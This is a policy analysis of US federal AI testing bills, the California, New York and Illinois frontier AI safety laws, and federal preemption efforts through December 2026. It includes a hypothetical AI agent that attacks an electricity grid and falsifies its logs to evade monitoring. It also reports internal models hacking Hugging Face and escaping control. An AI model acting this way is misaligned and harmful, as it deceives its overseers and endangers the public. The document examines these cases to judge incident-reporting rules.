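Under Romney's bill, the developer would run the test and the Commerce Department would review the results. Officials would have 90 days to do so and could then prohibit the release, giving their reasons. The developer could ask for a second review, which might take another 90 days, and could then appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who would have 90 days to decide. A company that lost at each stage could wait about nine months, longer than CAISI's 2026 estimate of DeepSeek's lag behind the American frontier. A model that passed the first review would have waited at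 most three months, a period Trump rejected as too long in May 2026.

Hawley and Blumenthal moved the testing to the Energy Department, which already does classified weapons work. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The duty would apply to anyone who had taken steps to begin a training run above 10^26 operations, so it could cover a model long before its release, which is an advantage over Romney's bill. But the department couldn't refuse a release because of what it found, so a developer that took part and supplied everything requested could release a model that had failed every test. The senators seem to have intended the programme to gather evidence, since the department would have to recommend a permanent system within 360 days and the programme would end after seven years.

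The Great American AI Act relied less on government testers. Developers would assess their own models under published frameworks, and auditors would check them. One opponent quoted in Roll Call objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing rules that might expose trade secrets.

In July, Warner revived the idea of government testing with a bill that would require developers to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center a model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A developer that failed to do so would be fined for every day the model was on sale without the agency's "voluntary security guidance", which the developer would have to obtain but could ignore. A developer that missed the deadline could avoid prosecution by withdrawing the model and giving the agency access within seven days.

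That is stronger than Executive Order 14409, which lets a developer decline the review. It also sets a minimum period for access, whereas the order sets only a maximum. But the NSA would hold copies of every frontier model's weights, making it an even more attractive target for foreign spies.

Warner's September bill lengthened the period to 45 days, replaced the NSA with an AI Safety Board, and let the board set enforceable standards. The draft by Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar would return to something like the power Romney proposed. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the government could block some models it judged unsafe, subject to the developer's challenge in federal court, and that developers would owe a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing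 catastrophic risks.

The right to go to court would improve on Romney's bill, which sent appeals to the department that imposed the ban. It would also improve on the Commerce Department's largely unexplained suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Over the same period, the criteria for coverage moved away from computing power. The two earliest bills used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Hawley and Blumenthal made theirs especially hard to update, because changing the definition would require an act of Congress. Warner's July bill and the Senate draft use a model's capabilities instead, as Trump's order does. Obernolte and Trahan used revenue to identify large developers, which exempts small companies but could also exempt a well-funded start-up that has built a dangerous model and not yet sold anything.

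The fines would also hurt smaller developers far more than larger ones. A fine of $1 million a day would ruin a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and could treat the same fine as a cost of doing business. Only the power to stop a release would seriously deter a company of that size.

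### Proposals to put CAISI into law

The Commerce Department created the federal testing centre, renamed it, and could close it without asking Congress. Committees in both chambers approved bills in 2024 to give it a basis in law, but neither bill reached the floor. Obernolte's bill had already replaced "safety" in the centre's name with "advancement and reliability".

He and Trahan tried again in the Great American AI Act, whose title on frontier AI begins with CAISI. According to Roll Call, the bill would require the Commerce Department to appoint a director for the centre, which would evaluate American and foreign systems and develop voluntary standards. Lutnick gave it a similar job in 2025. The main gain would be permanence, since a future secretary could not simply abolish the centre.

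A law making the centre permanent would not by itself solve its recent problems with leadership and secrecy. The law would also have to protect the director's independence and require publication, and Congress would still have to approve the centre's funding each year.

The other bills mostly bypass the centre. Romney's bill let the old AI Safety Institute offer advice but gave authority to a new office. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, while Warner first chose the NSA and then a new board. Stan reports that the people writing the Senate draft also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

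This disagreement matters in practice because a new board would start without the expertise that existing agencies have. CAISI has experience with five developers' models, the NSA has classified knowledge of hacking, and the Energy Department knows nuclear weapons. The board would have to hire from the same small pool of specialists. Giving CAISI a legal right to see models and requiring the other agencies to help it would probably be the quickest way to make the existing tests compulsory.

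In July 2026 Obernolte produced a separate bill, the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its stated purpose is federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Neither the title nor the stated purpose mentions security or China.

### The objection of 29 September 2026

Warner asked the Senate to pass his second bill on 29 September, the day Trump and six companies signed their accord. He used unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects, and Ted Cruz objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) gives the bill's full name as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. It is easy to confuse with Warner's July bill and with the Hawley–Blumenthal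 bill, which was introduced exactly a year before Warner's request.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives the fullest account of the exchange. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models, adopt safety plans, and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner called the request "as pared down as possible". His co-sponsor Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their shareholders.

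Cruz said he shared the concerns about AI safety but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He preferred a role for "independent judges" and wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He also spoke of a race with China and warned against legislating hastily or behind closed doors.

Cruz's procedural complaint has some merit, since the bill did not yet have a number and a law that sets binding standards for an industry ought to go through hearings and amendments. But Cruz chairs the committee that would hold those hearings, and he had cancelled a session on AI legislation before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. Warner must have expected someone to object, but his request at least made Cruz, the leading Republican on the subject, state his terms in public.

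The objection blocked the bill that day but did not defeat it, and Warner promised to keep trying. In a newspaper article published the same day, Hawley argued on national security grounds for compulsory testing of frontier models before release. His goal had not changed since 2025, but he now justified it in the way most likely to appeal to his party.

### Did the wording win Republican votes?

Advocates of security wording argue that Republicans who distrust "AI safety" will support the same tests if the stated purpose is to stop terrorists and China. Romney's bill is consistent with this, since he and Jerry Moran of Kansas were both Republicans. Cruz is stronger evidence, because he had compared even voluntary guidance to something from Orwell, yet by September 2026 he was negotiating a bill that might let the government block a model. He referred to biological and nuclear threats when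 he described the bill.

Other bills don't fit the argument well. Hawley sponsored the bill that covers scheming most extensively. Two more Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, joined Obernolte in releasing a draft that names circumvention of oversight. Warner's July bill, which relied on the NSA, attracted no co-sponsors from either party, according to the *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* page in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker. With so few bills, the sponsors' politics explain as much as the bills' vocabulary does. Events also matter, because Cruz's negotiations followed a summer of publicised attacks by AI agents.

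The bills' legislative record is less favorable to the argument. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists Romney's bill only as introduced. The bill had just two weeks before that Congress ended, and Romney was retiring, so its failure is little evidence about the effect of its wording. But none of the later bills that would impose duties on frontier developers passed either chamber.

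Security provisions did pass when they governed the military's own use of AI. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) records that the Senate approved its defence bill for fiscal 2026 by 77 votes to 20. The final law, which Trump signed that December, required the Defense Department to write security requirements for the AI it buys, create a team to assess models, and keep DeepSeek's products off its systems. It also set up a committee to study far more advanced AI, including systems that approach human abilities across most tasks. These provisions are useful, and a supplier might improve its security for all customers to keep a military contract, but a developer that sells nothing to the department has no duties under them.

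Congress has also acted on AI without mentioning national security. Cruz and Klobuchar wrote the Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. In January 2026 the Senate passed another bill, which would let victims of such fakes sue (Steptoe, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, 2026). No leading developer wanted to defend that abuse, and neither measure delays the release of new models.

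That comparison suggests that the burden a bill places on developers matters more than its wording. Security language can help a bill find a Republican sponsor, but it has not yet overcome the opposition to making companies wait for permission. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) listed Trump's resistance to regulation and disputes over state laws as obstacles in September. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the Great American AI Act the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it.

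The wording also causes problems even when a bill fails, because negotiators start from the familiar list of harms in earlier bills. Cruz's description of the Senate draft omits hacking and loss of control, the two dangers that had just caused real incidents. A duty to prevent catastrophic risks of any origin would cover both, so the definition of "catastrophic" may be the most important part of the text.

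### The position in December 2026

On 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) still described the Senate draft as the most likely route to action that year. Five days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the November elections had nearly disappeared. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" and further deliberation but no bill.

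Senators kept proposing alternatives. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a bill requiring a "kill switch", and Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wanted to ban superintelligence. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that senators expected none of these to advance.

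In early December the AI measures closest to passing were the chip export bills in the next defence package, which place no requirements on American developers' own models. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill on compulsory testing that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

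## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

Three states have placed legal duties on frontier developers, but Congress has not. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final vote of 29 to 8 in the state Senate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in early July 2026. In December 2026 only California's law was in force, and the other two were due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

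The laws share an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned, called "trust but verify". Developers decide how to manage the worst risks from their models and publish their plans, and state officials receive information that helps them check. No state sets a safety standard that a model must meet, and none can stop a release because a model looks dangerous.

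### The three laws compared

The table follows the statutory texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text is the engrossed bill, which predates the version Pritzker signed. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same penalties, enforcer and audit date for the signed act.

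| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Developers with full duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
| Must publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same | Same, plus results of a yearly outside audit |
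| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | None in the act | For the same staff as in California |
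| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | Same as New York |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The count of operations includes those used for later changes to a model. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the laws apply.

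Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and they must report critical safety incidents. But the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer could not be fined for hiding an incident, even though doing so would break the law.

To count as a catastrophic risk, the harm must also come about in one of three ways. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Without meaningful human oversight, it might carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. The last two cover a model's own misbehaviour, which Executive Order 14409 does not cover. The laws exclude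 harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere, and they do not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

### What developers publish and what they send privately

A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from models that it uses only internally. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. New York requires companies to describe all this "in detail", a phrase that is not in the California law.

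The company must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders were involved when it releases a model. It can put these summaries in the system card it already publishes. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full text for five years.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the state office must agree to any change. These summaries cover internal use that a federal review just before release could miss.

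The duties have some legal force because a large developer must follow its own framework and must not make materially misleading statements about it. Before these laws, a company that broke a published safety promise mainly risked embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. Now the attorney general can seek a fine for the broken promise, even if nobody was harmed.

### One incident under all three laws

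A hypothetical developer has $2 billion in annual revenue. At 9 a.m. on Monday 7 February 2028, its engineers discover that an AI agent assigned to fix internal software spent the weekend trying to break into an electricity grid's control system. The agent also falsified its activity logs to evade the company's monitoring. The attacks failed and nobody was hurt.

The developer first has to decide whether this was a critical safety incident. All three laws recognise the same four kinds:

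- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

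The agent's conduct fits the fourth kind, because it faked its logs during ordinary work and was attacking something that could cause mass harm. The company's lawyers might argue that a failed attack does not show a materially higher risk. If they accept that it does, the company owes these reports:

- By 9 a.m. on Thursday 10 February, a report to New York's office in the Department of Financial Services.
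- By the same hour, a report to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois.
- By Tuesday 22 February, a report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

California, New York and Illinois would all require the company to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if the agent still had access to the power grid and could cut power to a hospital.

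In its report, the company only has to give the date, explain why the incident qualifies and describe it briefly. The three laws do not require it to tell the public or the grid operator, or to switch the model off. But its framework must describe how it responds to critical safety incidents, and ignoring that plan would be a separate violation.

Missing all three reports could cost the company up to $3 million if these were its first violations. A company of this size takes in that much in about 13 hours. A second failure could cost up to $7 million, because the maximum rises to $3 million each in New York and Illinois. A prosecutor could seek more by alleging other violations, such as lying about its monitoring.

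An employee might report the incident if the company did not. California and Illinois would protect her from retaliation if her job was to assess or manage such risks. California also lets her recover legal fees if she wins in court. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, California requires the company to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. The Illinois bill contains neither provision. In New York she would have to rely on general employment law.

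Small changes to the story would remove the duty to report. None of the four kinds would apply if the agent had attacked the grid without deceiving the company and the attack had still failed. They also would not apply if a foreign intelligence service had stolen the model's weights but nobody had yet been hurt. The second gap is hard to defend, because a warning about stolen weights is most useful before the thief uses them.

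### What legislators gave up

California's law is much weaker than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* notes that earlier proposals included a "kill switch" and third-party audits. California's law has neither, and it gives developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident.

SB 53 also changed in the legislature. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version describes a threshold of more than 100 deaths. Legislators later lowered it to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which made the law stronger in that respect. But the earlier version would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change it.

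*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. The new protections do not cover a software engineer who comes across a dangerous flaw if managing such risks is not part of her job. She can still use California's general whistleblower law, but the new protections would have been most useful to employees without a formal safety role.

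New York dropped more from its bill, the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Willkie, 2025). It would also have required them to implement appropriate safeguards and describe their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final act contains none of these three requirements. The ban on unreasonably risky releases was the largest loss because it concerned the model itself rather than the company's paperwork.

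The amendment also delayed the law's start by more than nine months. The original act would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after becoming law.

In return, the legislators kept New York's 72-hour deadline and got a new office that can write rules and charge its costs to the large developers. From 2027, a large developer will have to file a statement naming its main owners and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Illinois has a similar requirement. Both states will publish lists of the companies that have filed, so outsiders can see which developers accept that the full duties apply to them.

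Illinois then restored part of what California had dropped. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the publication rules and followed its own framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call the audit requirement a significant step beyond the other two laws.

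### California's first year

The largest developers had little trouble meeting the first requirement of California's SB 53, since most had already published frameworks voluntarily. In December 2025, Anthropic added a document written specifically for SB 53. There is no official list of who has complied, because SB 53, unlike the two later laws, does not require developers to register.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first notable complaint, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI disputed this reading. The case shows why the exact wording of frameworks now matters, since the same sentence can be either a vague intention or a legal duty. No fine under SB 53 is publicly known.

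It is not publicly known whether any developer has reported a critical safety incident, because California exempts the reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year, starting on 1 January 2027. Because the law covers so few companies, the totals may reveal little about any particular failure, but even a total of zero would be informative given the events of 2026.

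The most visible test of SB 53 came that summer, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally hacked Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), neither that attack nor the similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed days later triggered a duty under the law. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

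Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the attack below the law's reporting threshold. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so of the four definitions, only the clause on deception could plausibly have applied. That clause requires both deception of the developer and a materially higher catastrophic risk. Wiener said Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

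OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. The company wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. These changes would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. They would also apply to OpenAI's competitors, which gives OpenAI a good reason to support a rule it expects to follow anyway.

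Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. But a governor's order cannot change a statutory definition, so only the legislature can make such attacks reportable under SB 53. The yearly review that the law requires covers the definitions of frontier models and developers, but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

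Two long studies assessed the laws that autumn. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather the evidence that later and better rules would need. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. They think much depends on officials' early choices, such as how much detail to expect in a framework and which incident reports to look at first.

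The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a critical first step and says more should follow. It recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that officials hear about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including one who now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another who works for Anthropic, which has to file them.

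In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compares all three laws and similarly concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Support from a think tank that usually favours light regulation suggests the approach has some appeal beyond the Democrats who wrote these laws.

### Does publishing a policy make a model safer?

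A company can comply fully with SB 53 and still release a dangerous model. The bill sets no particular standards, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the final version. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, so a company with weak safeguards could comply by describing them accurately and following them.

The penalties may even encourage developers to make vague promises. A developer can be fined for breaking a promise to delay any model with a specified hacking ability, but it is almost impossible to show that it broke a promise to "consider appropriate measures." Officials could counter this by demanding more detail. New York's office is best placed to do so because the state's law already requires detail and lets the office write rules.

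Enforcement is the other weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The group quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

Defenders can point out that publication allows other kinds of pressure. Researchers can compare companies' limits, and journalists can notice when a limit disappears. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI's framework was public. A company that wants to weaken its policy must also publish a reason, which may be uncomfortable if the real reason is that a competitor has just released a better model.

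Illinois's audits partly address the complaint about verification, but auditors check only whether a company kept its promises, not whether those promises were good enough. Companies also choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee does not depend on the result. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California is also interested in mandatory audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the evaluators' work and its pitfalls.

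The laws probably make it harder for a developer to abandon precautions quietly, but do little to make a careless developer adopt good ones. New York's original ban on unreasonably risky releases would have addressed such carelessness, but a court would have had to decide what was unreasonable for a technology that few judges understand.

### Do the laws burden innovation?

Critics of the version of the RAISE Act passed in June 2025 warned that it could slow innovation and fracture national policy, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. That version's ban on risky releases gave them a stronger case than they have against the final act, because a rule that can prevent a launch burdens a developer far more than one that requires a report about it.

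Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* replies that much of SB 53 codifies what large companies already claim to do, so the law mostly holds their competitors to the same practices. This answers the objection about cost well, but it also supports critics who think the law does too little. If companies were already taking these steps, the law mainly stops them from quitting later. Brookings also expects some start-ups to adopt similar practices because customers and investors will ask for them. That would be a cost for small companies, although the laws do not impose it.

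Levi and colleagues complain that the Illinois law adds to a patchwork of state rules. Wiley, another law firm, calls New York's version a "unique state standard" in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and lists the 72-hour deadline among its differences from California's law.

The three laws differ only slightly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that the California and New York laws have the same scope, apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. A developer can therefore satisfy all three states by writing one framework, reporting every incident within 72 hours, making some extra filings and undergoing one audit a year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)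 concludes that the three laws have effectively created a national compliance standard.

That standard will hold only if later states copy it. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A state law with a different definition of catastrophic risk would cause developers much more trouble than one with only a shorter deadline.

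To reduce duplication, officials can also let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's reporting rules, if its reporting standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses this option and then does not follow the federal standard violates state law, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding through the states. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it also requires equivalent audits. Executive Order 14409 would not qualify in any of the three states because it does not require incident reports.

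### How much of the federal reporting duty the states replaced

Unlike Biden's Executive Order 14110, none of the three states' laws requires developers to report very large training runs in advance. The registers in New York and Illinois will list the large developers, but not what they are training. Unless a developer reports an incident or an assessment of internal use, state officials may not learn about a new model until the public does.

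State laws come closer to replacing the federal duty to report safety tests. Under Biden, the federal government was entitled to the test results themselves, and the Commerce Department kept companies' answers confidential. State law requires only summaries, so government specialists now get less information. Outside researchers get more, because anyone can read the summaries published with a new model.

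State law is also weaker on model weight security. Developers no longer have to tell the government who holds the weights. They describe their security practices in a public framework, which understandably will not give much detail. They do not have to report a theft of the weights unless someone is hurt.

The state laws omit two other parts of the federal duty. They do not require owners of very large computing clusters to disclose them, and they do not cover specialised biological models, which the Biden order covered. The state definitions apply only to models trained on broad data for general use, so a tool built solely to design proteins is exempt however much computing power went into it.

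The state laws include provisions that the federal duty lacked, including deadlines for reporting incidents, a legal duty for companies to follow their own safety policies and, in two states, protection for employees who speak up. California and Illinois may pass incident reports to federal agencies, and New York may share them with other government bodies, but none of the three has to, and no federal agency has to respond. If a report pointed to an imminent attack with a biological weapon, state officials would need help from federal officials, who might not have known that the model existed.

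## Federal attempts to override the state laws

Since 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried several times to override state AI laws. No attempt had cancelled or suspended the California, New York or Illinois frontier safety laws by December 2026.

### How preemption works

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt states expressly by barring them in a statute from regulating a subject. Courts can also infer preemption when nobody could obey both laws, when the state law obstructs what Congress intended, or when federal rules cover a subject so fully that they leave no room for state law. An agency's regulations can have the same effect, but only if Congress gave the agency power to make them.

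An executive order instructs federal officials and does not bind states. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts Trump's December 2025 order with the Airline Deregulation Act, in which Congress itself limited what states could do. Before the order can stop a state law from being enforced, the Commerce Department must identify the law and refer it to the Justice Department, which must then sue and win an injunction. Until then, companies must obey the state law. The Justice Department also needs an existing federal law that conflicts with the state's, and Congress has passed hardly any laws on frontier AI.

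| Attempt | Did it reach frontier safety laws? | Federal rules offered instead | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium (2025) | Yes | None | Removed by the Senate |
| Defence bill (late 2025) | Unclear | None agreed | Dropped |
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | Not named, but not exempt | A possible disclosure standard | In force; no frontier law challenged |
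| White House framework (March 2026) | No exemption required | Left to Congress | Not enacted |
| Colorado lawsuit (April 2026) | No | None | State replaced its law before a ruling |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Yes | Similar duties | Narrower bill followed |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Yes, by name in the sponsors' summary | Similar duties | Sponsors rewriting the clause |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Probably | Duty of care and power to block a release | Talks stalled |

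### The moratorium and the defence bill

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation into a large budget bill. The moratorium made no exception for catastrophic risk, so it would have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which state legislatures were still considering.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* attributes the removal to opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans. Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests, because supporters such as Ted Cruz voted with the majority once the moratorium was sure to fail.

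In November, with Trump's public support, House Republican leaders tried to attach an override to the annual defence bill. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected. Neither chamber voted on a text, so it is unclear whether the override would have spared SB 53, which was already law.

### The December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that the United States is in a race for supremacy and that 50 "discordant" state standards would slow its companies down. The order set several processes going:

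- The attorney general had 30 days to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on that list would lose certain broadband money, and other agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws.
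- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.

Trump criticised only one state law by name, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. But the Commerce Department's list must include any law that makes developers disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment, and the frontier laws mostly require disclosure. The FCC's standard would compete with those laws even more directly. The order also lists subjects that the administration's proposals to Congress must leave to the states. These include child safety and state governments' own use of AI, but not frontier safety.

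The broadband condition applies to "non-deployment" funds, the part of a federal programme's money not needed to build networks. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ AI Litigation Task Force 2026*, a weaker source than the order itself, puts these funds at $21 billion nationwide. The grant conditions may matter more, because agencies can consider asking a state to sign a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law while it receives their money. If California signed such an agreement, SB 53 would remain law but the state could not enforce it during that period.

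The Justice Department announced its task force in a memo of 9 January 2026 (Werner, 2026, *U.S. Justice Department Forms AI Litigation Task Force to Challenge State Laws*). The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March, but in late April, Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) still described it only as having been due. A late list also delays the FCC, because its 90-day period starts when the list is published. Congress created the FCC to regulate communications and probably never gave it power over how developers test AI models.

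### The March 2026 framework

The order also told Trump's advisers to write a proposal for Congress. The White House published it on 20 March 2026 as the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, and asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The framework cannot override state laws unless Congress enacts it, which Congress has not done.

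Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had helped defeat the moratorium, proposed a more specific trade in her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. According to her office's summary, the bill would override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. In return, large developers would have to write risk protocols, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security.

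### The lawsuits so far

xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 to stop its algorithmic discrimination law from taking effect on 30 June. The Justice Department joined the case later that month. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order.

The law required developers and users of AI to guard against decisions that disadvantage protected groups, even unintentionally. According to its press release, the Justice Department argued that this requirement violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, partly because the law exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. That argument does not obviously apply to a law about catastrophic risk.

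No court ruled on xAI's lawsuit over the Colorado law. Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement on 14 May that relies mainly on notices to consumers, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuit was probably only one cause of the change, since Colorado legislators were already trying to amend and delay the law when xAI sued.

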